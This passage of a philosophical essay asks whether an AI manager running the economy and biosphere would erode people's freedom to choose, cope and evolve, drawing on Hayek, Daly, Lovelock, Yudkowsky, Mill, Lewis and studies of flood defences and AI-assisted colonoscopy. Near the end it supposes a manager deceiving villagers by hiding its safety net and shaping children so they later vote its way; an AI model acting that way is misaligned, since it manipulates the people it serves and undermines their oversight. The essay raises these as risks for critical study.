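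*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a computational planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. A formula scored each on unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other losses. The planner did much better, with an average loss of about 0.10, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. Fernández Salguero explains why this shows little about real economies. The planner could use the full table of which industries supply which, while the firms could not, and in a typical run about 41 percent of sectors had no firm. The formula also counted rights violations as a loss, but the program fixed them at zero for the planner. A defender of liberty would want to know how far planning violates rights, and the simulation could not measure that.

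Central calculation need not take choices away from people. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where information is held from where it is processed. In an election or an auction, many people hold the information, and a central body works out the result. An auctioneer decides who gets the painting, but does so from bids that people were free to make. The farmer is restricted because the valley's manager chooses her crop without any such input from her. AI may weaken Hayek's argument about knowledge, but it does not supply the ranking of ends, and nobody has yet tested its effect on that argument by letting an AI plan a real economy.

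### Submarines, spaceships and slack

Hayek wrote about economies and largely took the natural world for granted. Herman Daly extended the argument to the biosphere in *Growth and Laissez-faire* (2013), an essay on the website Resilience. He begins with the fact that the economy is part of the Earth, which doesn't grow. If the economy kept growing until it took in the whole planet, people would have to manage everything that now manages itself, and would allocate and price "every amoeba, every molecule, and every photon". Daly calls this "central planning raised to the thousandth power". He also criticizes economists who hope to correct market prices until they reflect every effect on nature. Somebody would have to work out all the corrections, and Daly regards such a market as rigged.

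Daly thinks the complexity of managing the whole biosphere would make civilisation collapse long before the task was complete. He also has a political objection. People who live close to the limit of what their surroundings can support need strict discipline, which is why a submarine has a captain with absolute authority rather than a democracy. Freedom leads to disagreements and mistakes, which a society can tolerate only if it has more resources than it needs to survive. In *Envisioning a successful steady-state economy*, Daly (2018) calls this excess capacity "a necessary condition for freedom and democracy".

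Daly's submarine example proves less than he claims. A navy would probably put a captain in charge even of a submarine with plenty of spare air. Farmers around Valencia have lived with scarce water for centuries under officers they elect, who rule strictly on who may open which sluice. Scarcity there has led to tight rules without a master. Daly's argument does support the claim that a smaller margin leaves less room for individual choice, whoever makes the rules. The operators of Biosphere 2 could bring in oxygen from outside, but a fully managed Earth would have no outside to draw on, and one village's mistake with a river could affect everybody.

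A capable machine could make it easier to leave some resources unplanned. Suppose a new irrigation system cuts the water needed for a hectare of crops from 5 units to 4.5. With crops and marsh valued at 2 to 1, the best plan is now 48 hectares of crops and 52 of marsh, and the total value rises from 140 to 148. This plan still uses all the land and water, because the machine has used the saved water to grow more crops. It could instead have left 20 hectares, watered only by rain, for the villagers to use as they liked. The other 80 hectares would then hold 64 of crops and 16 of marsh, for a total of 144, which is still more than the original 140. The machine will choose this option only if someone has set it to value unplanned land.

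Optimisation tends to use up spare resources, and Daly sees the same tendency in economies without a central planner. In the 2018 article he cites the Jevons paradox, in which people who learn to use a resource more efficiently often use more of it. Better forecasts can also reduce slack, because a manager that can predict next year's harvest needs a smaller granary. A reserve that only the manager may open doesn't help a farmer who wants to experiment, because she needs land on which she can risk a failed crop without answering to anyone else.

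The British scientist James Lovelock had worried about full management for a different reason. He proposed in his Gaia hypothesis that living things together keep the Earth fit for life, for example by regulating its temperature. In his book *Gaia* (1979), he warned that people who disabled this regulation would be left with "the permanent lifelong job of planetary maintenance engineer". They would have to choose between "permanent enslavement on the prison hulk of the spaceship Earth" and billions of deaths, after which the survivors could let the living world recover.

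Forty years later, Lovelock expected machines to take over the job. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, Appleyard describes the argument of Lovelock's last major book, *Novacene* (2019), which Appleyard helped to edit. Artificial beings that think thousands of times faster than people would be about as vulnerable to heat as people are, so they would keep the planet cool for their own sake. The best way to do that would be to preserve its living things, including humans. Lovelock was cheerful about this prospect, even though humans would be the machines' inferiors.

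Machines would remove the drudgery of managing the biosphere, but people would still be unable to stop. If the living world no longer regulated itself, switching off the system would kill most of the people who depended on it, even if they disliked its rules. Billions of people already depend on artificial fertiliser and could not safely give it up, but they get it from many factories under many governments, and a country that quarrels with one supplier can usually turn to another. Lovelock's early warning also suggests a way out, since people might be able to switch off a system that kept natural regulation working.

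### Planning the economy but not nature

Some advocates of planning share much of this suspicion. In *Half-Earth Socialism* (2022), the environmental engineer Pendergrass and the environmental historian Vettese propose planning the economy so that about half of the Earth can go wild. Vettese told Saint-Loubert-Bie, in an interview also titled *Half-Earth Socialism*, that he had tried to "out-Hayek Hayek". Hayek modelled his view of the economy on living nature, which is too complicated for anyone to know fully. Vettese argues that nature should therefore be at least as hard to control as the market, and that it is inconsistent to reject economic planning while hoping to manage the climate by geoengineering. In his view, if people have to control something, it should be the economy.

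Pendergrass and Vettese take their idea of planning from Otto Neurath, a Viennese philosopher and economist who led planning for the short-lived Bavarian Soviet Republic in 1919. Neurath called it "pseudorationality" to think that a single measure such as money could guide every decision. He wanted planners to calculate in natural units, such as tonnes of steel and hectares of forest, and to draw up several complete plans for the public to choose from. Pendergrass and Vettese present Kantorovich's linear programming as perhaps the first practical method for planning this way.

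Neurath had studied war economies, and Kantorovich worked out how heavily trucks could be loaded to cross a frozen lake into besieged Leningrad. Hayek draws the opposite lesson from war. He says a general has one supreme goal, whereas an economic planner has to choose between the goals of different people. In peacetime, Leningrad would have had no single goal comparable to getting food across the ice. Pendergrass says in Saint-Loubert-Bie's interview that when Kantorovich later found a way to reduce waste in making railway wagons, he was denounced for sabotaging the nation's supply of scrap metal. Soviet officials let reformers optimise single factories and industries but never the whole economy. Pendergrass and Vettese attribute this to planners and managers who would have lost their power over resources.

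In their proposal, a planning bureau would draft alternatives for a world parliament or a referendum. They jokingly call it Gosplant, after the Soviet planning agency Gosplan. They worked through examples for ten billion people, first aiming to give everyone 2,000 watts of power, limit warming to 2°C and return half of the planet to nature. If transport and industry still ran mostly on liquid and solid fuels, no plan could meet all three aims, even with everyone vegan, because biofuel crops would take too much land. Lowering the power target to 1,500 watts made the aims compatible, as long as virtually everyone was vegan. Nature would then have 57 percent of the habitable surface, up from 15 percent now, biofuels 26 percent and farming 18 percent. At 1,000 watts, with tight restrictions on private cars, nature's share rose to 70 percent. In the most hopeful plan, with everything electrified,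 people could have 2,000 watts each, leave 81 percent of the land alone and stay below 1.5°C, and up to 24 percent of them could eat meat.

Pendergrass and Vettese call this a toy example and say that simple linear optimisation can't run the world. They use it because it makes the trade-offs easy to see. But natural units don't remove the need for a ranking. In the earlier example, a planner could refuse to put any value on marsh, require at least 60 hectares of it and then grow as many crops as possible. The result is 40 hectares of crops and 60 of marsh, the same as when crops and marsh counted 2 to 1. Whoever chose the number 60 still decided how much bread to give up for the marsh. The watts and the half of the planet in the Gosplant plans are numbers of the same kind.

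Choosing among four plans gives people more say than voting on one, and Hayek grants that majorities can form when people choose between a few alternatives. He also points out that a parliament can only accept or reject a finished plan, since its drafters can describe almost any part members object to as essential to the whole. With four finished plans, the drafters still decide which options to leave out. In the example, Gosplant leaves nuclear power out of its first calculations, partly for simplicity and partly because the anti-nuclear movement helped to bring about the revolution. A voter who wanted nuclear power and a larger energy quota would have to hope that parliament sent the drafters back to work. People on the losing side would also have to accept the winners' decision about their diet and their car, though Pendergrass and Vettese exempt Indigenous nations and perhaps some traditional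 herders from near-universal veganism.

Defenders of the plan could fairly reply that any environmental law binds people who voted against it. Hayek accepts laws that set general rules, but he distinguishes them from decisions about particular cases. A ban on draining marshes leaves a farmer free to do many other things, while a quota for each kind of food and fuel leaves her much less freedom. Pendergrass conceded to Saint-Loubert-Bie that, as Hayek argued, nobody can centralise all the knowledge, even with computers, and that trying to would put too much power in one office. He instead favours planning at several levels, with local bodies making many of the decisions, and the techniques weather forecasters use to keep correcting an imperfect model with incomplete observations. People may be harder to forecast than weather in one respect, because they can react to the forecast. A factory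 manager who knows how the planners use his reports, for example, may well change what he writes in them.

A planner also cannot fully separate the economy from nature. Farms, forests and fisheries belong to both, and a rewilded half of the planet would still depend on what happened to the air and rivers of the other half. But rewilding half the planet is very different from full control, because the wolves and marshes in the wild half would be unmanaged.

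The authors disagree most about what to leave free.

| | What a common authority would settle | What it would leave free |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek | General rules that apply to everyone | What each person makes, buys and works at |
| Neurath | One complete plan in natural units | The public's choice among several such plans |
| Kantorovich | Accounts and indices for the whole economy | Decisions by local bodies that use these figures |
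| Lovelock in 1979 | No planetary maintenance, if people can avoid it | The living world's regulation of itself |
| Daly | Limits on the total use of resources | Trade within those limits, and a large part of the ecosystem |
| Pendergrass and Vettese | Quotas for energy and food, and the use of land | About half of the Earth, many local decisions and the choice of plan |

Daly's arrangement would need much less agreement than Gosplant's. He would have governments cap the total use of basic resources, starting with fossil fuels, auction the permits and let people trade them. A council in the valley could similarly reserve 60 hectares for marsh and leave the other 40, with 200 units of water, to whoever bought or inherited a share. Rich farmers might outbid poor ones, though Daly would use the auction money to cut taxes, mainly for the poor. The council would still have to decide how much bread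 to give up for the marsh, but it would decide once, for the whole valley, and the farmer could sow her 2 hectares with rye without explaining why she wanted it.

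## How people lose the ability to cope

A farmer may own her 2 hectares and need nobody's permission to sow them, but still have little to cope with by her own skill and effort if a manager fixes whatever goes wrong there. Help can leave people with the same result whether they work well or badly. It can also gradually weaken them, because those who rely on protection may stop practising and preparing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, separates these two dangers in *Free to Optimize* (2009), a blog post on how a far more intelligent being could help people without harming them.

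### Help that cancels effort

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI knows a man's mind and circumstances so well that it can forecast he will earn $999,750 without help. Its target for him is at least $1,000,000, so it gives him $250 and leaves, and he earns the rest as forecast. By one count, he made 99.975 percent of the money himself. But if he had been going to do no work, the AI would have foreseen that and given him the whole million, so he would have reached the target either way.

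Another AI gives him $1,000,000 however much he earns. He earns $999,750 and ends up with $1,999,750, whereas he would have had $1,000,000 if he had done nothing. This AI gives him 4,000 times as much as the other one but controls him less, because every dollar he earns adds a dollar to his total.

The same can happen to a harvest. Suppose the farmer grows 6 tonnes of grain if she does the minimum, and 9 if she works hard and picks her sowing date well.

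| | Grain with little effort | Grain with much effort | Difference her effort makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| The manager tops every harvest up to 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The manager makes up half of any shortfall from 10 | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| The manager always adds 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

A hard-working farmer gets 1 tonne from the manager that tops up and 3 from the manager that always adds the same amount, yet only topping up makes her work irrelevant. (A lazy farmer would prefer it, since it leaves her with 10 tonnes and not 9.) If a manager makes up a share *s* of any shortfall from 10 tonnes, a harvest of *h* becomes

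*h* + *s*(10 − *h*) = (1 − *s*)*h* + 10*s*.

Each extra tonne she grows then adds only 1 − *s* tonnes to what she has. The loss grows with *s* and is complete only when *s* is 1. Welfare systems have the same effect when a benefit falls by a pound for every pound a family earns. A manager could instead guarantee her only 5 tonnes. She would never starve, and the difference between growing 6 tonnes and growing 9 would still be her own doing, because both are above the guarantee.

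One objection is that the man's effort still matters, because Yudkowsky's AI pays him before he works, and if he then stops he will have only the $250. Yudkowsky answers with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Some players take both boxes, because the money is already in place. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, because players who do so almost always find the million. He likewise reasons that if the man were going to be idle, the AI would have given him a million instead of $250. Anyone who would take both boxes can reject this reasoning. But the farmer's case doesn't depend on the puzzle, because a manager that tops up the grain after the harvest needs no forecast.

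Human helpers rarely cancel out a person's efforts so completely. They can't foresee or offset everything, so the outcome still depends partly on what the person they are helping does. Yudkowsky thinks the closest human parallel is parents and children, and even parents can't steer a child in fine detail.

Yudkowsky raises an odd consequence of his own account. Suppose the generous AI gave away its $1,000,000 because it was aiming at a total of exactly $1,999,750. The gift, the earnings and the total are the same as before, but the AI would now have given more if the man had worked less, so his effort no longer affects the total. The value of his work therefore seems to depend on how the AI decided on the gift. Yudkowsky accepts this. He says nobody minds who cures cancer or how, but people do care how they come by their own living.

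A reader's simpler answer, in a comment under the post, is that what matters is how the helper would have acted if the man had worked more or less. This removes most of the oddity. The farmer needs to know only how the manager's deliveries vary with her harvest, not how it reasons, and two managers that follow the same rule for different reasons leave her equally free. Two farmers could still do the same work, end up with the same grain and differ in freedom because of something that never happened. This is no stranger than saying that an insured homeowner and an uninsured one are in different positions even if neither house ever burns down.

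### Stable rules as a remedy

Yudkowsky takes his remedy from the law, where courts follow earlier decisions even when a later judge might know better, so that people can sign contracts and make plans knowing how courts will rule. A powerful helper could likewise give people "a world that works on improved rules", stable and simple enough for them to understand and use, and then stay out of individual cases. People could rely on these rules as they rely on gravity when they learn how it works and build aeroplanes accordingly, instead of praying to it to spare their aeroplane.

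In an earlier post, *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagines a helper that sets up such rules, fades into the background and disappears when nobody needs it any more. He adds that he would not program this vision directly into an AI, because he thinks its designers should derive its values from what humanity would want on reflection, not from their own ideals.

The manager's rules have to be predictable, and they also have to let different choices lead to different results. If the manager made rain fall in the valley on the same dates every spring, whatever anyone had sown, the farmer could plan around the rain as she now plans around the seasons. The rule "Every harvest will be brought up to 10 tonnes" is also clear and stable, but under it nothing she does affects how much grain she has.

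Another of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that the rules people would want could be simple. A rule that no child may starve, for instance, takes judgement to apply, so living under it might be like living under a mind. Yudkowsky replied that judges also reason in complicated ways, but other people can predict them because humans think alike. He conceded that a manager much cleverer than the villagers would be harder to predict. He also thinks modern legal systems already fail his test, since nobody can know all the regulations.

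Fixed rules also have an ecological drawback. If rain always falls on fixed dates, it will sometimes fall when the river is already full. The manager must then either break the rule or let the river flood, and if it allows the flood, its choices no longer determine the outcome. Yudkowsky's remedy is therefore an alternative to full control, and villagers who wanted it would have to accept some of the floods that full control was supposed to end.

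### What flood defences do to readiness

People may also stop relying on their own abilities because they believe that help is certain. Flood researchers study a version of this called the levee effect. The term usually refers to people building houses on land that a levee keeps dry, so that a flood that overtops the levee destroys more than it would have before the levee was built. But people behind a levee may also feel safe and take fewer precautions.

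*Insurance, public assistance, and household flood risk reduction*, a survey of more than 1,800 people in Austria, England and Romania, found that large flood defences were associated with lower preparedness. According to The Water Network's *Before the Flood*, this link appeared in Austria and England but not in Romania. But households took more precautions where governments gave them information or practical support, and the survey found no sign that people prepared less because they expected compensation.

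*Exploring public and private flood adaptation with an empirically grounded socio-hydrological model* (Carr, Seebauer and Lun, 2024) uses 3,770 responses to four surveys of households in flood-prone parts of Austria, conducted between 2014 and 2020. Households that had lived through a flood rated the threat about 0.6 standard deviations higher than those that had not. In the paper's model, which is built from these data, flood damage prompts people to protect their homes, but the protection decays fairly fast. In a statement from TU Wien, her university, Carr says that public defences are a good thing but that because of them "many people forgo precautions that would still be very sensible". She doesn't conclude that governments should build fewer of them. ProgramBusiness' *New Research Maps How Public Flood Protections Shape Private Preparedness* (2025) reports that private precautions could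 not make up for weaker public protection in the model.

There is less evidence for this effect than its familiar name suggests. *Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022) notes that researchers have hardly tested for it in Australia, where one earlier study relied on 50 business owners in a single town. If a survey finds fewer precautions behind levees, the reason could be complacency or good sense, because a family with a sound levee has less reason to buy a barrier for the front door. The Austrian surveys count insurance policies, emergency plans and equipment. A family could get all of these again after a scare, so going without them is more a loss of readiness than of ability.

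The surveys do not suggest that people behind levees become helpless in general. They neglect one rare danger, flooding, but still run shops and raise children. A levee protects people only from floods, while a fully managed valley would protect them from everything at once.

### Doctors who work with AI

A study of Polish doctors comes closer to measuring skill. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres began to use software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on the date of each examination determined whether the software was on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three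 months after. The nineteen doctors involved had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working unaided, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. With the software on, they found one in 25.3 percent, no better than their unaided rate before it was introduced.

Something other than the software may explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. Busier doctors may also have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search the bowel. Rates fell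 furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, as chance alone would tend to produce. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill these doctors had practised for an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off, which would mean their habits changed before their ability declined. Budzyń and Romańczyk told a medical news service, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious when they later replied to letters about the study, calling it hypothesis-generating and saying that researchers still had to find out whether the effect was real.

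In one of those letters, which has the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) instead describe the result as skill reallocation, in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to something else. They think this becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off.

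A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent, and their first and last figures did not differ significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. The trainees' results are hard to interpret because their first and last phases were on average 17 months apart, and doctors in training improve anyway. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and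 colleagues suggest that unaided performance may dip while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, and recover once they stop using it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though it followed only six doctors.

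All these doctors worked in a profession whose members could still do the job unaided, and most had learned it before the software arrived. Children in a fully managed valley might never see a harvest that depended on people, and in time nobody could teach them to bring one in. Acemoglu and colleagues' model of vanishing general knowledge describes a loss of this kind, but no study has observed one across a whole society. Societies also often lose skills without becoming helpless. Few people can shoe a horse today, but a country that suddenly needed farriers could train them because some people still practise the trade. A valley that kept a few working farmers could likewise train more.

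Villagers who could no longer feed themselves without the system would be less free even if the manager never failed and they never missed a meal, because they would be in no position to refuse the system's terms.

### Freedom from having to cope

People are often freer when they have less to cope with. A child vaccinated against measles doesn't have to survive the disease by her own efforts, and nobody thinks she has missed something. A family living below a dam can plan a spring wedding without watching the river. The Breakthrough Institute's signatories make the same point about people who no longer have to work the land. If each of these changes is good, a critic of full control has to explain why all of them together would be bad.

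The farmer's table partly explains this. A vaccine works like the manager that always adds 3 tonnes. It removes one danger, but the child's later efforts still succeed or fail as they would have, and nothing is taken away when she succeeds. Because she is alive and well, she can also attempt more. Being spared one task is liberating when other tasks remain in which effort makes a difference, and under full control there would be none. This argument doesn't establish how many such tasks a good life needs, and somebody who found two or three enough could welcome a great deal of management.

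Critics can value coping without valuing hardship, even if they sometimes sound as if they are praising both. Hardship that people have not chosen, such as a drought, gives them no control over their lives. The philosopher Ned Hettinger does see value in being open to nature's influence, but that is a separate claim. The villagers can reasonably want a say over their conditions, including which hardships to remove. Villagers who argue about a dam, pay for it and keep it in repair have coped with the river by building it. If the manager built the same dam overnight, it would protect them from floods just as well, but they would have had no part in it. People driven from their homes by a reservoir have often had no say either, and for them a dam can be an imposed hardship.

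People can have a say in a decision and still lose the ability to cope. If the villagers voted unanimously for full machine control, they would have had a say once, but the next harvest would no longer depend on them. In a large population, one vote among thousands is also a weak substitute for deciding when to cut one's own hay.

### Chosen challenges

People who miss the effort could perhaps get it from challenges they choose. People already climb mountains that have cable cars and grow tomatoes that cost more than the ones in the shop. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and he thought games would be the main thing left to do in a utopia where everyone had everything. When Yudkowsky proposed a world of stable, understandable rules, one of his readers thought of Dungeons & Dragons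 and World of Warcraft. These games meet his conditions better than the law does, because the player can learn the rules and her result depends on how she plays.

Chosen challenges have an advantage over droughts because nobody is forced to face them. They also maintain skills, which is why van de Sande and colleagues want doctors to practise with the software off. This practice is useful to doctors because the software may fail, but in a valley where nothing fails it would only be a hobby.

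Games usually have no consequences outside themselves. A villager who loses at chess eats the same dinner as the winner. This is a matter of degree, because a climber can fall and a gardener eats the tomatoes she grows. But a climber could fall only if the machine manager allowed it. If it caught every climber, climbing would become a kind of game. If it let some of them die, it would be giving up control over something that matters a great deal.

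Designers can also make effort matter less inside a game. Many racing games speed up the cars at the back to keep the finish close, so a good driver gains less from driving well, roughly as a good farmer gains less from farming well under topping up. A manager that adjusted each villager's challenges to keep her contented would also make her effort matter less, however hard the challenges felt.

The manager could even deceive people, hiding its safety net so that they kept their granaries full. Yudkowsky considers and rejects this, because people can want to steer their own lives and not merely believe that they do. The philosopher Robert Nozick tested the same intuition with his imaginary experience machine. An honest manager would have to give people control of real things and not intervene. It might give the farmer a field, for example, and never make up for a poor harvest. She could grow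 her rye there and go short of bread in a bad year. She would be coping again, but only on that field, and she would still have no say over the river or the woods around it.

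## How people lose the freedom to evolve

Suppose the manager leaves the farmer that one field, and her family grows rye on it for two hundred years, which leads to changes nobody planned. They save seed from the plants that survive late frosts, so the rye gradually becomes hardier. Neighbours come to like dark bread, the dialect gains a word for its crust, and weddings move to September, when the rye has been harvested.

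People's bodies, culture and surroundings can all change without a plan, and each affects the others. Most of the world's adults digest milk badly, but among cattle herders in northern Europe and parts of East Africa, different mutations that let adults digest it spread over several thousand years. The mutations were useful because the herders drank milk, which they could do because they had pasture for their cattle.

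A manager of the whole biosphere would control people's surroundings most directly, and through them could influence culture and even genes. In a 1958 essay excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2019), Hayek describes the mind as "a pattern constantly changing" as people try to adapt to their surroundings. He rejects the idea that people first had minds able to conceive of civilisation and then built it. If the mind does develop by adapting, a manager that kept the river, the woods and the weather the same for centuries would remove one source of new ideas without forbidding any. Other sources would remain, since people also change their ways when they are bored, lose an argument or like a stranger's cooking.

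### How fixed targets narrow change

If the machine manager has a target for wheat from a slope, it treats a field of rye there as a shortfall and corrects it in the first season. A taste for dark bread takes decades to form, so nobody finds out what the correction prevented. A more tolerant manager might allow some experiments, but it would choose them by comparing their forecast results with its targets, and a new word or a new kind of bread would not help meet any target.

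The manager may also raise the people who will later judge it. If it runs the schools and kitchens and the village's children never taste rye, they will see little reason to allow it when they vote on the question thirty years later. Even if officials count every vote honestly, the manager will have largely determined the result.

Fixed targets would affect human biology more indirectly. If every couple had two children and all of them survived, natural selection would almost stop, but mutation and chance would still alter the gene pool. To hold the gene pool at a target, the manager would have to choose people's partners or embryos, which would be a grave interference with parents even if human evolution didn't matter. A dialect drifts without a plan, but through what people choose to say. Gene frequencies drift without anybody doing anything, so a population that stops drifting has not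 lost a freedom that anyone was exercising.

### Mill's experiments of living

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defends the freedom to try "different experiments of living". He argues that because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, they need to compare ways of life by living them, just as they compare opinions by arguing. Mill admits that few experiments would improve on custom. But every good custom began with somebody who did it first, and people without originality can't tell beforehand what originality will do for them. He concludes that even people who don't want to be different benefit from leaving eccentrics alone.

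Those arguments all appeal to results, so a manager that knew how each experiment would turn out could answer them. But Mill also complains that hardly anyone sees "intrinsic worth" in individual spontaneity, and he says a sensible person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". He imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn and even say prayers. Although their corn would presumably be just as good, he thinks replacing people with them would be a considerable loss.

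Right after the remark about a person's own mode, however, Mill returns to results. He says a man can't get boots that fit unless the shoemaker measures him or has a warehouse full of them, and that lives are harder to fit than boots. A machine manager could measure each villager very exactly and tailor a life to fit. But if it chose for the villagers, they wouldn't get the practice, and Mill thinks people develop judgement and self-control only by choosing. He treats that development as part of well-being, so a well-fed villager who had never chosen anything important would have had a worse life for it, and the manager's results would not be as good as they looked.

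John Stuart Mill noticed that a society can change a great deal without being free. In the Europe of his day, everyone had to dress alike, but the fashion could change once or twice a year as long as everybody changed together. A machine manager could similarly give every village in a valley new crops and new songs each spring. The valley would keep changing, but only in directions the manager had set.

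Parts of Mill's argument support machine management. He defends experiments that people make at their own risk, but in a valley with one river, many experiments put the neighbours at risk too. In a passage anthologised as *Individual Freedom*, he allows despotism over peoples he calls barbarians, provided it aims to improve them and succeeds. A machine far cleverer than any human could place all of humanity in that category. Mill's main historical example is also weak. He says China had been stationary for thousands of years, but its farmers had adopted maize and sweet potatoes from the Americas, and its population had more than doubled since 1700.

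### Hayek on uses of freedom that nobody can foresee

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek rests the case for freedom almost entirely on ignorance. He had earlier objected that planners lack a common ranking of ends and the facts that people on the spot know. In the later book, part of which the Foundation for Economic Education printed as *The Case for Freedom*, he argues that nobody knows who will find something valuable or what it will be. People benefit mostly from freedoms that others use. A freedom that one person in a million will use may be worth more to everyone than a freedom they all use, so the manager could not learn what permission to grow rye is worth by surveying how many villagers want to grow it. Allowing only the experiments with foreseeable benefits would not help either, because Hayek is defending freedom for the sake of the experiments whose benefits nobody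 can foresee.

Hayek writes that if people were omniscient, "there would be little case for liberty", and he denies that liking freedom gives people a claim to it. He therefore gives up the part of Mill's case that doesn't depend on results. A manager with perfect foresight would defeat Hayek's argument, though he adds that free people make perfect foresight impossible. The manager could predict the villagers completely only after it had stopped them from doing unpredictable things. But it would only have to do better than the villagers' own trial and error, which Hayek admits is wasteful and sometimes ruins people who deserved to succeed.

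Hayek's other point, which is harder for a manager to answer, is that people's goals change along with their methods, and nobody knows what a later generation will find good or beautiful. A manager that hit all of today's targets might still be failing by standards that people would have reached if left alone. Hayek imagines a civilisation that permits only actions with predictable results. It would have no disappointments, but it would come to a standstill with many improvements still to find, because nothing would happen that anyone could learn from. He opposes giving one agency the exclusive right to try things, not organisations as such.

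It is hard to say what would make the later standards better. Hayek thinks which values last will depend on whether the groups that hold them succeed or decline, but he warns against concluding from this what anyone ought to value. A cruel belief, for example, can spread because its believers win wars.

### Populations that explore and populations that perform

Evolutionary models give Hayek's argument a more exact form. United Nations University's *The evolution of ecological structure* describes simulations in which firms move about a landscape of possible techniques, with better techniques at higher points. Some firms stick to what they do, while others keep trying variations. The explorers lose money at first because most variations are worse than existing practice. But a few are better, and the firms that use them grow. Eventually the explorers eliminate the firms with fixed behaviour.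 Allen and McGlade (1987) had similarly argued that biological selection favours populations that keep some variability.

A small example shows what the advantage depends on. Two villages each have 100 fields. The first sows its best wheat in all of them and harvests 10 tonnes per field, or 1,000 tonnes. The second sows the same wheat in 90 fields and tries new crops in the other 10, which average only 6 tonnes, so it harvests 960. Then a blight permanently halves the wheat's yield. One of the second village's new crops is a rye that yields 9 tonnes per field, so the next year the village sows the rye in 90 fields, keeps 10 for trials and harvests 870 tonnes. The first village harvests 500 tonnes a year until it finds a substitute. If that takes three years, it harvests 1,110 tonnes less than the second village over that time. Before the blight, the trials reduced the second village's harvest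 by 40 tonnes a year, so it would take almost 28 years of them to lose as much.

Exploring would be well worth it if a blight came every ten years. If one came every century, the trials would lose more grain than they saved, though a tonne of grain is worth more in a famine than in a good year. If none ever came, the trials would only lose grain.

The simulated firms likewise gain from exploring because their landscape keeps changing. Competitors respond to each success, so the best technique doesn't stay the best. The United Nations University chapter grants that if every technology were at a peak that never moved, exploration would bring no advantage and evolution would end. *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend* gives a related result for a simulated population that lives through a series of eras with different conditions. The population's versatility,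 roughly the number of ways it can adapt, can increase without limit only if conditions keep changing.

These models therefore support exploration only where the future is uncertain, and full control would remove much of that uncertainty. A manager that prevented every blight and kept the climate steady would keep the landscape from changing. The villagers' experiments would then be useful mainly as insurance against the manager's failure, or as a way to discover goals that its targets had left out. The models can't show the value of new goals, because the modeller decides in advance what counts as height on the landscape.

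The models also don't show that unplanned evolution has good results. More than 90 percent of the species that ever lived are extinct, as the United Nations University chapter points out, and a new behaviour can spread by reinforcing itself even if it harms the whole system. Human evolution has caused suffering too. In regions with malaria, selection has kept the sickle-cell gene common because one copy protects against the disease, but children with two copies become seriously ill. If people wiped out malaria, the gene would slowly become rarer, and no reasonable person would keep malaria so that selection could continue. A defender of the freedom to evolve can agree, because her argument requires only that people should be able to change in ways nobody has chosen for them. This includes changes for the worse, but she doesn't have to recommend them.

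### Lewis on power over later generations

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the literary scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis argues that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, "with Nature as its instrument". A passenger who buys an aeroplane ticket does not gain the power to fly, because the people who own, sell or license the aeroplane could turn her away. Others can also use aircraft to bomb her and radio to mislead her. Through contraception, people now alive decide who will exist later. Lewis says this would be so even if nobody abused that power, since majorities would still have power over minorities under public ownership.

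This claim goes too far if it is about all power over nature. A woman who knows how to set a broken bone or save her own seed has a power that others can't easily withhold. The claim fits the valley much better, because whoever sets the manager's targets decides when it rains for everyone.

Lewis argues that each generation has power over those that follow, and that each limits its predecessors' power by altering the environment it inherits and rebelling against tradition. He imagines an age, in the hundredth century, that can make its descendants whatever it likes. Those descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, however wonderful their machines, because that age would have already decided how they would use those machines. Full control would block both forms of resistance. If the grandchildren let the marsh spread, the manager would drain it again, and it would have raised them not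 to want a marsh.

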